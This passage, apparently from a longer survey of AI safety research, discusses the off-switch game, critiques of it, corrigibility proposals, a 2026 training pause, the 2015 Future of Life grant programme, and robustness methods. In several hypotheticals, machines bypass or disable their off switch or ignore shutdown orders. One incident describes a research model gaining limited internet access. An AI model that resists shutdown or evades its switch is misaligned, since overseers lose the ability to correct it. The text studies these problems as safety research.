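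### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, tried a different approach, with some funding from the Future of Life Institute. Their machine aims to do what is best for a certain person but is unsure what that is, and it has no fixed goal of its own.

In the game, the machine is considering an action. The person knows how good or bad the action would be for her, but can't write her preferences into a program. The machine can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the machine off.

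Suppose the machine believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

| The machine's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| Defer to a person who errs a tenth of the time | 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6 |

The last row uses a general formula from *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017). The value of deferring is the gain from good actions that the person allows, minus the loss from bad actions that she allows by mistake. With these numbers, deferring remains the best choice as long as she errs less than about 43% of the time.

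The machine gains by deferring because the person's decision carries information. If she decided by coin flip whether to allow an action, deferring would be worth −1, and the machine would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with lightning, which can also shut a machine down but gives no information about whether its plan was good.

Now suppose the machine is certain that the action is worth +10. Acting at once is worth 10. Deferring is also worth 10 if the person never errs, but only 9 if she errs a tenth of the time. If the machine is instead certain that the action is worth −20, switching itself off is worth 0, and deferring is worth 0 if she never errs or −2 if she errs a tenth of the time. In both cases the machine gains nothing by deferring, because it is already certain of the action's value, and it does worse if she might err.

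The calculation uses the machine's beliefs, so a machine that is certain gets the same answer whether it is right or wrong. This is why a fixed goal is dangerous, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that some uncertainty about the goal makes a design safer. They warned that too much uncertainty makes the machine less useful, because it keeps asking about things it could have decided well by itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same results in a version where the machine learns the person's preferences with real machine-learning models.

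### Objections to the game

The original paper already limits its result to people who choose reasonably well. It gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the child an off switch. A machine that allows for human error will sometimes overrule people, and Neth shows that even a little error is enough for this to happen.

In Neth's example, the machine considers booking a hotel for a woman named Alice. It believes that the value of the booking to her lies anywhere between −10 and 90, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If the machine asks first and Alice always answers correctly, it books in 90% of cases, at an average value of 45, which makes 40.5. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth

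0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This is less than 40 as soon as ε exceeds about 1.2%. Alice may mumble, lie or fool herself more often than that.

The machine may be right to ignore unreliable answers. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell that, when people aren't perfectly rational, a machine that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that obeys literally. Neth accepts this argument for a machine whose starting beliefs are reasonable. But the game was appealing because engineers would no longer have to write down human preferences correctly. If deference depends on the machine's starting beliefs about those preferences, engineers have to specify those beliefs correctly instead, which may be just as hard. Neth also notes that machines built to give extra weight to the worst case may avoid new information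 altogether, because it might mislead them.

People also often know less than the machine. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, again with Russell, describe an assistant that is about to run a program to delete files. The user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the program was written for the old or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

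| | Program for the old version | Program for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by saying yes only on the new version, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If it runs old programs without asking and asks only about new ones, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. A perfectly rational user is therefore better off if the assistant sometimes acts without asking her.

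The example also suggests a remedy, which is for the assistant always to tell her which kind of program it has. She could then make every decision herself and allow only the matching programs, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that one side can safely make all the decisions if the other can pass on everything it knows. Partial measures are less dependable, and giving the user somewhat more information can even make the assistant defer less often.

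Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a further limit of their game, in which the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about what she wants. Suppose the machine in the first example could disable its switch, find out by itself whether the action was worth +10 or −20, and then decide. This would be worth 6, more than the 4.6 it gets by deferring to a person who errs a tenth of the time. A machine that is good at learning about people may therefore have little reason to defer to them.

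This wouldn't matter much if the machine always learned the right thing. Soares and colleagues raised the problem before the game existed, with the example of a machine told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The machine might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would study the question carefully. But it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubts about the goal itself.

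Carey's main example is a programming error. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. In one case in ten, a wrong sign makes the machine value the −50 at +54. The risky action then scores higher than the safe one whatever the person wants, so the machine ignores her instructions, including an order to shut down. The error coincides with the −50 outcome in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, while the best possible outcome is worth 2.

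If engineers instead hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the person can secure an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and shutting the machine down if it ignores her. This works only if the faulty machine can't bypass the switch. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on as little as possible, ideally on one small, verified module, rather than on all of a machine's beliefs being correct.

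Another answer is to make deference a goal in its own right. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five separate goals: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and its task. They are weighted so that the first four always take precedence over the task. Nayebi presents this as the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, including versions with many steps and incomplete information. The proofs apply to an agent that already has these goals, and giving them to a trained network is still a problem of specification and validity.

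### Stopping a running system in 2026

OpenAI's current arrangement for halting its models is closer to Carey's recommendation than to the game. The company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also runs its frontier training without live internet access, which limits what a model could do before a halt.

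*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* included a similar question in 2015, about standard ways of "automatically shutting down all of a distributed system". The question appears under security, alongside alarms for a sealed-off superintelligence.

A central halt doesn't depend on the model's goals or its uncertainty about what people want. It doesn't fix the model, but it gives engineers time to do so. The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. A model that produces 100 words a second could write 3,500 more in that time, in addition to whatever it wrote before anyone noticed the problem.

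## The 2015 grant programme and the people it connected

The Future of Life Institute opened a grant competition in January 2015, the month Elon Musk gave it $10 million. Computer scientists could apply for money under the headings of verification, validity, security and control, which the paper also uses.

### The call for proposals

The Future of Life Institute's request for proposals, published as *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), offered about $6 million in a first round of grants to researchers at universities and other non-profit institutions. Project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 would support a small group for up to three years. Centre grants of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million would pay for a new centre to study AI policy, including forecasts of how AI might develop.

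The Institute gave example topics in computer science, law and ethics, economics, and education. Its computer science list consisted of the four kinds of robustness, described in almost the same words as the priorities document but without the informal question for control. The Institute called the list "very incomplete" and referred applicants to the longer survey. It expected to spend very roughly 50% of the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education, but it set no quotas.

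Projects had to aim at making AI more robust or beneficial, not more capable. The Institute gave priority to research that would still be useful if AI came "to greatly supersede current capabilities". It also gave priority to work on near-term problems whose solutions were likely to be important first steps towards solving long-term ones.

The Institute also wanted to support research that would otherwise go undone because it was too speculative, too long-term or out of fashion. It therefore told applicants that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally be a poor candidate for funding from DARPA, a company's research budget or the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large US government funder of research.

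This condition fitted badly with parts of the priorities document. Two of its examples of promising near-term work, HACMS and SAFE, were DARPA programmes. Researchers who wanted to verify an ordinary operating system or design safer hardware were following the document's recommendations, but could expect the Institute to tell them to seek funding elsewhere.

### From 300 applications to 37 grants

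Applicants for project grants sent in a summary of 300 to 500 words. Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, reported about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to write full proposals by 17 May, and a panel made the final choice in late June. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reproduces the press release of 1 July in which the Institute announced 37 winners, about one in eight applicants.

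The panel could afford that many projects because a second donor, the Open Philanthropy Project, added $1,186,000. The charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures had created Open Philanthropy to make grants. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) gives two of its reasons for contributing. The panel would otherwise have had to reject good proposals, and the Institute had to spend Musk's money evenly over three years, at $2 million a year. Under that restriction, the panel could have spent no more than $2 million on projects that lasted only the first year. Open Philanthropy's money paid for shorter projects, and its staff also persuaded many applicants to spread their work over more years.

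The Institute advised finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and the results fit this advice. Five of the 32 project grants were between $98,400 and $100,813, and seven were smaller, although the minimum in the call was about $100,000.

Small budgets may have affected which subjects received grants. Several applicants told GiveWell that they had considered withdrawing because applying took so much work for so little money. They stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions did not return for the second round. GiveWell suspected that the budgets were part of the reason, and that this partly explained why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. The clearest exceptions are Fuxin Li's project on predicting when a deep network will be wrong ($121,642) and Kaj Sotala's on whether such networks can learn moral concepts ($20,000).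 Deep learning was already missing from the priorities document, so the budgets are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Why the published totals differ

Published figures for the size of the programme differ. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, which announced the programme and summarised the winning projects, gives the largest. The institute's later web page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the smallest. The institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives a total and lists every grant with its amount.

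| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $11 million | Musk's $10 million plus Open Philanthropy's $1.186 million, including $4 million that the Institute kept for later rounds |
| About $7 million, or $7.1 million | The first round: $6 million from Musk plus Open Philanthropy's share |
| $6,704,830 | The sum of the 37 amounts in the annual report |
| $6.5 million | The same 37 grants on the later web page, without an explanation |

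The first two figures are consistent with each other, but the money available for the first round and the sum of the grants differ by about $480,000, which the annual report doesn't explain. The listed amounts are also only recommendations, because the Silicon Valley Community Foundation held the money in a fund and made the payments on the Institute's advice. Later changes to some payments might account for the figure of $6.5 million, but that is a guess. The itemised list is the best basis for comparing fields.

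### How the money was spread across fields

Thirteen of the 37 grants went to work other than technical research. The table compares the result with the Institute's expectations. It counts forecasting as policy, as the call did, and conferences as education.

| Area | Expected share | Grants | Sum | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 50% | 24 | $4,006,883 | 60% |
| Policy and forecasting | 20% | 5 | $1,793,930 | 27% |
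| Law, ethics and economics | 15% | 4 | $455,210 | 7% |
| Education and conferences | 15% | 4 | $448,807 | 7% |

Policy received more than its expected share only because of the one centre grant, which gave $1.5 million to a centre shared between Oxford and Cambridge and led by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The other four policy grants came to less than $300,000. Law, ethics and economics received less than half of what the Institute had expected, and so did education.

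The table roughly sorts the technical projects into the four kinds of robustness, based on the main question each project addressed according to the Institute's summaries. The Institute didn't classify the projects this way itself. The table uses the document's definitions and counts projects about false assumptions as validity.

| Kind of robustness | Grants | Sum | Lead researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
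| Verification | 5 | $784,213 | Aiken, Ermon, Kumar, Platzer, Steunebrink |
| Validity | 12 | $2,174,138 | Conitzer, Dietterich, Evans, Herd, Li, Liang, Ouyang, Rossi, Russell, Sotala, Weld, Ziebart |
| Security | 1 | $98,532 | Rubinstein |
| Control | 4 | $550,000 | Christiano, Fallenstein, Veloso, Weller |
| None of the four | 2 | $400,000 | Parkes, Wellman |

The verification grants stayed close to the priorities document. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to make it easier to verify systems that combine software with physical motion, such as cars and aircraft. He had already used his tool KeYmaera to analyse ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes the networks in the Reluplex experiments. Ramana Kumar of Cambridge proposed building simple agents that reason about changes to their own programs, to study the logical obstacle that Gödel's theorem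 creates. The project of Bas Steunebrink, of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, is a borderline case because he rejected proof as a way to keep self-modifying systems safe. He wanted such systems to make small, reversible changes and test them against experience.

**Validity.** More than half of the technical money went to validity. Three validity projects, with $589,939 between them, were about learning what people value. Owain Evans of Oxford proposed methods of inverse reinforcement learning that allow for people's procrastination and impulsiveness. Three other projects, with $675,000, aimed to build ethical rules or moral judgement into machines. Long Ouyang's project was about programs that write other programs from a user's examples. Such a system may take a request too literally, for example by answering "a" when a user asks for a word that starts with that letter.

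Another four validity projects, led by Thomas Dietterich, Fuxin Li, Percy Liang and Brian Ziebart, dealt with learned models that meet unfamiliar or unrepresentative data. They were the programme's closest work to robustness in the narrow sense, and they received $711,049, about 11% of the total. They also make the ranking uncertain, because the January version of the priorities document discusses guarantees for machine learning under verification. If these four grants are counted there, the two categories are nearly equal, with $1,495,262 for verification and $1,463,089 for validity.

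Benja Fallenstein's $250,000 grant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes up nearly half of the money counted under control. The project summary's main example is corrigible agents, but the project also covered other subjects, including how to find the parts of a machine's model of the world that a goal refers to, which is a question of validity. The control total is therefore probably a little too high.

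The two projects outside the scheme both involve many systems, while its four headings each concern one system at a time. David Parkes of Harvard studied how to design rules for large numbers of AI systems that belong to different owners, and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan studied how trading programs could destabilise financial markets. In both cases, every system might do exactly what its owner wants and the overall result could still be bad.

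### The single security grant

Security received one grant, about 2.5% of the technical money. Benjamin Rubinstein of the University of Melbourne proposed software for finding weaknesses in learned models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Security Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*. The software would treat an attack as an optimisation problem, repeatedly making small changes to an input or to the training data in the direction that harmed the model most. In the Future of Life Institute's *Cybersecurity and Machine Learning*, Rubinstein worried that existing methods were too theoretical for security staff, who have no time to redo the mathematics for every new system.

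The security passage of the priorities document had left out this kind of attack. However, none of the grants focused on the passage's main subjects, such as secure hardware and programming errors, or on containers for dangerous AI. The rule on other funders is a likely reason, since DARPA was already paying for secure computers. But the rejected proposals are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether few security researchers applied or the panel turned them down.

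Two other projects could also be counted under security. Li's started from the fact that invisible changes to an image can fool a neural network, and Wellman's included a search for weaknesses that traders could exploit. Including both would bring security's total to $420,174, which is still less than control's.

### What Open Philanthropy made of the results

Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme a year and a half into the projects. Its judgements come from people close to the work. Daniel Dewey, one of the three drafters of the priorities document, had helped the Institute run the competition and had since become Open Philanthropy's programme officer for risks from advanced AI. The Institute's staff also read the review before publication.

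Dewey thought four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more seemed promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. He had little confidence in this ranking because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. The review deliberately leaves most projects unnamed, so we can't tell which kinds of robustness these thirteen addressed.

The reviewers were less positive about many of the other grants. They thought at least some of six policy and strategy projects would probably have gone ahead without the programme. They thought the same of eight grants to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken an interest in AI risk. Two further grants went to programmes that teach reasoning skills, which Open Philanthropy later supported separately. The groups the review describes cover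 at most 29 grants, so the reviewers did not assess at least eight others in this way.

Open Philanthropy repeated the Future of Life Institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops as a rough measure of how many researchers the programme had reached. According to the Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017), the 87 workshops include those that grant holders only attended, and the grants paid for 15. The count of papers may also be too high, since the Institute's list of publications for 2016 includes a technical report and a working paper alongside conference papers.

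More seriously, Open Philanthropy had also become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that are nominally about AI safety but in practice continue work the researchers would have done anyway. The Institute had tried to prevent this by excluding projects that suited ordinary funders, but such a rule is hard to enforce because a researcher's next project normally grows out of the last one. Platzer, for example, openly proposed to extend a tool he already had, and the priorities document had asked for this kind of verification.

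The published papers are no easier to classify. The Future of Life Institute lists a 2016 paper by Aijun Bai and Stuart Russell among the results of Russell's grant. The paper describes how a planning program can treat very similar situations as one, so that it can look further ahead. This makes the planner more capable, and the grants were not meant to fund capability for its own sake. But Russell's proposal included the question of how a machine should divide its time between thinking and acting, and faster planning is relevant to that.

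Low budgets may also have encouraged researchers to continue what they were doing. Open Philanthropy noticed that many three-year projects had about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. With that budget, a professor can more easily add a question to existing work than start a new line of research.

### From the review panel to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and sat on the Institute's review panel. He argued for 11 proposals in the first round, and 10 advanced. Four of the 10 received grants, the panel rejected another four, and the outcome of the remaining two is unclear from Open Philanthropy's notes. Open Philanthropy believes none of the 10 would have advanced without him. It doesn't name the four funded proposals, and nothing indicates whether they are the four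 Dewey thought most useful.

Two of the grant holders were Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, and Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford. Christiano received $50,000 for a project called "Counterfactual Human Oversight". He proposed that a system should do what a human operator would have done if she had been involved in the decision. For example, if a pharmacist can check only ten of 500 orders a day, an automated dispenser would handle each of the other 490 by predicting what she would have decided if she had looked. Christiano noted that the system may predict her decisions wrongly, and that some decisions may be too complicated for her to judge without help.

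In June 2016 Amodei, Christiano and Steinhardt, who had all taken part in the Institute's programme within the previous year, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Chris Olah, John Schulman and Dan Mané. The paper became one of the best-known agendas in the field. In its acknowledgements, they credit the programme with supporting Christiano.

The programme's influence on the paper is harder to establish. Steinhardt's $88,050 grant paid for a summer school in reasoning and was unrelated to his machine learning research. Amodei was already advising Open Philanthropy on AI risk when he joined the panel, and Christiano was well known among the few people who worked on the subject. In such a small field, almost any $7 million AI safety programme would have involved some of the people who wrote the next important paper, and they might have met and written it without the Institute.

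There is better evidence that the programme gave these people occasions to work with others. Steinhardt ran a workshop called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. The programme helped to fund it and the Institute helped to organise it. Open Philanthropy thought that the workshop had helped to build the field. It brought the subject to researchers who would not have attended a meeting about superintelligence.

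### The National Science Foundation

Russell's contact with the NSF is an example of influence on a much larger funder. According to Open Philanthropy, Hector Munoz-Avila, a programme director at the NSF, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter of January 2015. Russell then argued that an NSF call for proposals in its Robust Intelligence programme should include some language like that of the Institute's call. The only NSF document among the review's sources is a letter inviting research on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves.

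Open Philanthropy credits the open letter with part of this contact but isn't sure that the grants played any role. It is even less sure about DARPA's explainable AI programme, which it thought might be partly due to the same rise in interest, though it had no specific evidence. If the NSF began funding such work, that would count as a success for the Institute, although under the rule in its own call, similar projects would no longer have been good candidates for its grants.

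### Links to DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had commented on the priorities document, and the company's founders signed the open letter. DeepMind's leaders therefore knew the Institute's ideas, but they did not necessarily get their interest in safety from it. The founders had reportedly already asked for an ethics board when Google bought the company in 2014.

Viktoriya Krakovna is a more direct link. She was one of the Future of Life Institute's contacts for the grant announcement, and the Institute records that in 2016 she helped run a session on AI safety at a meeting held by OpenAI. She later joined DeepMind as a safety researcher. Her move brought knowledge of the 2015 programme to DeepMind, but DeepMind was hiring people for their research ability, which is enough to explain why she went there.

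The firmest connection is a joint paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, which the Institute lists as a result of Bostrom's grant. It deals with systems that learn from rewards while people sometimes interrupt them. If nurses often stop a delivery robot in one corridor, the robot gets less reward there and may learn to avoid the corridor or the nurses. Armstrong and Orseau described a way to make the learner ignore the interruptions in its training data, so that they don't affect its later choices.

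This paper is about control, but it came out of the $1.5 million grant for a policy centre. Sorting the grants by their proposals therefore understates what the programme did for control, and perhaps for other kinds of robustness.

### Later money for the same people

Dewey's move to Open Philanthropy mattered more for funding than any of the 37 grants, because he continued to decide on money for AI safety after the Institute's first round ended. Open Philanthropy gave Liang a $25,000 planning grant in March 2017 and then a larger one. Liang's list of possible topics included robustness to adversarial attacks. In 2018 Dewey was the investigator for a group of Open Philanthropy fellowships. One went to Aditi Raghunathan, a student of Liang's who wanted to make machine learning provably reliable. Dewey was also one of two investigators for a later group that included Dan Hendrycks, whom Open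 Philanthropy described as a Berkeley doctoral student advised by Steinhardt and the computer scientist Dawn Song. Hendrycks went on to lead the 2021 agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*.

Some of this later money also went to security. Dewey was the investigator for a $100,000 gift to Stanford for research led by Dan Boneh and his student Florian Tramèr on attacks against learned models. Open Philanthropy said that such research examines how models perform in the worst case, and that it expected excellent work of this kind to be very important for AI safety. The gift was slightly larger than the Institute's total spending on security in 2015.

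## What the funded robustness projects did

Four of the 2015 grant holders studied how trained models behave on unfamiliar or deliberately altered inputs, which the priorities document had barely covered. Three of these projects led to methods precise enough to compare with later results.

### The proposals

In a summary that the Future of Life Institute published, Fuxin Li of Oregon State University noted that neural networks make many more errors on adversarial examples, which are images altered by "slight pixel-level perturbations" that are "not even perceivable by human eyes". Li proposed to estimate how much people can trust a network's answer by measuring how far a new image is from the kind of data the network handles well. A robot could use this estimate to avoid a dangerous manoeuvre.

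Percy Liang of Stanford described three barriers to deploying learned systems safely:

- Training fits the visible answers and not the reasons for them. A self-driving car may do well in validation tests although its training never captured the human values behind the right answers.
- Existing methods assume one set of test conditions, so they reveal little about how the car would behave in a natural disaster.
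- Most systems cannot detect that their assumptions have failed, and "will happily continue to predict and act".

In verification terms, these barriers are an incomplete requirement ψ, an assumption φ that may be false, and the lack of an alarm when φ is false. Liang's technical abstract, in the Future of Life Institute's *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*, proposes a remedy for each. Researchers would train models to cope with every set of conditions in a "safe" family, infer the hidden process behind the answers, and test the assumptions while the system runs so that it can switch to a fallback if they fail.

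Thomas Dietterich, also of Oregon State, described early AI research as work on "known knowns" such as chess, where the program has complete information. From the 1980s, in his account, researchers also worked on "known unknowns", such as the chance of ice on a road, which a program can express as a probability. His project concerned "unknown unknowns", the aspects of the world that designers never anticipated. He wanted systems that notice unexpected changes, turn to people for help, and rule out unsafe actions before they look for the best one.

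Brian Ziebart's proposal dealt with overconfidence in statistical models, which often become more certain in unfamiliar situations, where people become less certain. He wanted a model to prepare for the worst case consistent with its training data. For example, if a model that reads road signs is trained on data with no night scenes, the data rule out very little about signs at night, so the model should assign nearly equal probabilities to the possible answers. The method assumes *covariate shift*, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its correct answer does not.

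### Estimating a model's error without labels

Suppose a hospital buys a network trained at other hospitals to recognise pneumonia, and has thousands of its own cases but no confirmed diagnoses to check the network against. In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) showed that the hospital can still estimate the network's error if each case contains three independent pieces of evidence.

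A simplified version with yes-or-no answers shows why. It follows an idea that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. One model judges each patient from an X-ray, another from a blood test and another from a recording of the patient's breathing. They are right with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, which are the same for sick and healthy patients. Their mistakes are independent, so an error by the X-ray model says nothing about whether the blood-test model also erred. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

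*a*₁₂ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Let *c* = 2*p* − 1, which is 0 for a model that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one. The formula then becomes 2*a*₁₂ − 1 = *c*₁*c*₂.

The hospital can count agreements without knowing a single diagnosis. Suppose the X-ray and blood-test models agree on 74% of patients, the X-ray and breathing models on 66%, and the blood-test and breathing models on 62%. This gives *c*₁*c*₂ = 0.48, *c*₁*c*₃ = 0.32 and *c*₂*c*₃ = 0.24, and therefore

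*c*₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So *c*₁ is 0.8 and the X-ray model is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the blood-test model and 70% for the breathing model. A majority vote of the three would be right for 90.2% of patients.

This example shows several conditions of the general method. The hospital needs more than two models, because a product of 0.48 fits accuracies of 90% and 80% as well as 98% and 75%. It must also know that the models are better than chance, since accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 70%. In Steinhardt and Liang's example, someone swaps the meanings of the digits 0 and 1 after training, and no amount of unlabelled data can reveal the change.

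Each model's predictions must also be informative. If the breathing model were right only 51% of the time, it would agree with the other two on 50.8% and 50.6% of patients. With 10,000 patients, chance typically shifts such a rate by half a percentage point, so the result would be mostly noise.

Independence is the hardest condition to satisfy. Suppose the X-ray and blood-test models have the same accuracies as before but share some mistakes, and therefore agree on 84% of patients. The calculation then gives the X-ray model an error rate of 2.4% instead of the true 10%, because it treats agreement on shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy. The hospital can't detect this from the agreement rates, because it has only three and needs all of them to estimate the three accuracies.

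Steinhardt and Liang extended this idea from counting mistakes to measures that also account for a model's confidence. Their main example is the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. It is 0.11 if that probability is 90% and 2.30 if it is 10%. Developers need such a measure for training because a slight change to one parameter usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged.

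Their method has five steps:

1. Split each input into three parts, or *views*, that are independent of one another once the true class is known. The model must score every class separately from each view and then add up the scores. A neural network may produce the scores for each view.
2. Calculate the average scores on the unlabelled data, and the average products of scores from two and from three different views.
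3. Solve for the unknowns. Because the views are independent, these averages depend only on how common each class is and on the average scores that each view gives when a particular class is correct.
4. Match the classes found in this way to the model's labels, choosing the match with the lowest error.
5. Calculate the expected loss,

*R* = E[*A*] − Σⱼ πⱼ (*m*₁ⱼ + *m*₂ⱼ + *m*₃ⱼ)

Here πⱼ is the share of class *j*, and *m*₁ⱼ, *m*₂ⱼ and *m*₃ⱼ are the average scores for class *j* from the three views when *j* is the correct class. *A* is the term that turns scores into probabilities, and it can be calculated without labels.

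The method uses only averages because a full description of how the scores vary would require a number of examples exponential in the number of classes. Economists had long used this approach, the *method of moments*, for similar reasons.

The number of examples needed to assess one finished model grows with the number of classes, in practice roughly with its cube, but not with the number of parameters. The sample-size bound for learning is much larger because it has to cover every rule that training might pick. Steinhardt and Liang's theorem doesn't require the new data to resemble the training data, and doesn't assume covariate shift.

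They tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Ordinary pictures do not come in three independent parts, so they made some that did. They chose a digit, picked three pictures of it at random, and combined them by taking every third pixel from each. They trained a model on 10,000 of these images. Then they changed the brightness of the pixels in 10,000 test images according to each pixel's distance from the centre, with a strength *a* between 0 and 10, and estimated the model's error on those images without using the labels.

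The estimates were accurate. The usual alternative, measuring the error on held-out images from the training conditions, gives the same figure however strong the distortion is. Steinhardt and Liang also used the unlabelled images to train the model further. Under weak distortion, the retrained model did worse than the original, but under strong distortion it did nearly as well as one trained on the distorted data. Retraining generally worked even when the original model had learned from only 300 labelled images, though the results varied more.

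The researchers built the method's main assumption into the data, so the experiment shows that the method works when that assumption holds. In a real picture, a person who writes thick strokes in one corner writes them everywhere, so the parts aren't independent. The theory can allow for a few subtypes, such as different ways of writing a 4, if they can be distinguished by their scores. Steinhardt and Liang called the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their work and left open how much dependence the method could tolerate.

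In the conference version of the paper, Steinhardt and Liang acknowledge a grant from the Future of Life Institute and two fellowships. Kumar's *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (2016) lists the paper among the results of Liang's project.

The method has not removed the need for known answers. Training three networks on the same task is not a reliable way to get the three views, because such networks often share mistakes, as adversarial examples show. Modern chatbots also write free text instead of choosing among ten digits. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, it still relied on tasks whose results a program could check. The form of the result is still useful, because Steinhardt and Liang replaced the vague assumption that new data resemble old data with a φ that people can state and dispute.

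### Detecting categories that training never covered

An average error doesn't show which answers are wrong. Liang gave Kumar the example of someone asking a system how many painkillers to take, where "I don't know" is better than a wrong number. Another paper from his project, by Khani and colleagues, describes a system that either answers correctly or abstains. It translates questions such as "What is the population of Texas?" into a formal language that a computer can process. Liang (2017) said in a talk that the system answers "don't know" exactly when two models disagree. For example, if the training questions didn't make clear whether "big" refers to area or population, two models might interpret it differently, and the system would abstain.

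Under the paper's modelling assumptions, every answer the system gives is correct. The researchers trained it on 800 questions about US geography and tested it on 280. Perfect precision is not enough for users, because a system could achieve it by abstaining from almost every question.

Dietterich's group looked for a guarantee on detecting inputs that belong to no known category. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) start with the example of a program that identifies insects in freshwater samples for environmental monitoring. If a sample contains a species missing from the training data, an ordinary classifier will assign it to one of the species it knows, and scientists may draw the wrong conclusion. They call such inputs *aliens* and aim to raise an alarm for a chosen share of them, say 95%, with as few false alarms as possible.

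The method uses an anomaly detector, a program that scores how unusual each input looks. It is difficult to choose the score above which the alarm should sound, because nobody has labelled examples of aliens. Liu and colleagues instead use a clean data set, which contains only known species, and an unlabelled mixed set, like an ordinary sample from a river. A share α of the mixed set consists of aliens.

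Let *F*₀(*t*), *F*ₐ(*t*) and *F*ₘ(*t*) be the shares of known insects, aliens and the mixed set that score at most *t*. The mixed set consists of the other two groups, so

*F*ₘ = (1 − α)*F*₀ + α*F*ₐ

which gives

*F*ₐ = (*F*ₘ − (1 − α)*F*₀) / α

Both quantities on the right can be measured. The method picks the highest threshold at which the estimated *F*ₐ is no more than 5%.

For example, suppose a sample of 1,000 insects comes from a river where 10% are aliens, and 90% of the clean set and 81.5% of the river sample score below a certain threshold. About 810 of the 900 known insects should then be below the threshold, but 815 insects are. The other five must be aliens, so the threshold catches 95% of the 100 aliens. The alarm sounds for 185 insects, of which 95 are aliens and 90 are false alarms that a scientist has to check.

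The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the detector. A poor detector gives known insects and aliens similar scores, so the threshold has to be lower and more known insects set off the alarm. Anyone can therefore replace the 2018 detector with a better one, and the theorem will still hold.

Scientists will rarely know α exactly, but an upper limit is enough if aliens tend to score higher than known insects. Overestimating α makes the method more cautious, which can cause many more false alarms. If the scientists in the example set α at 20% instead of 10%, the estimated *F*ₐ becomes the average of *F*₀ and the true *F*ₐ. Bringing this average down to 5% requires a threshold so low that at least 90% of known insects set off the alarm. In six standard datasets, Liu and colleagues found that overestimating α by up to one percentage point raised detection by 1 to 5 points but raised the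 false-alarm rate by as much as 33.6 points.

The calculation is also sensitive to chance. In the river sample, random variation typically shifts the figure of 815 by about 12, which swamps the five aliens that the method is trying to count. To control this error, the two datasets must each contain more than

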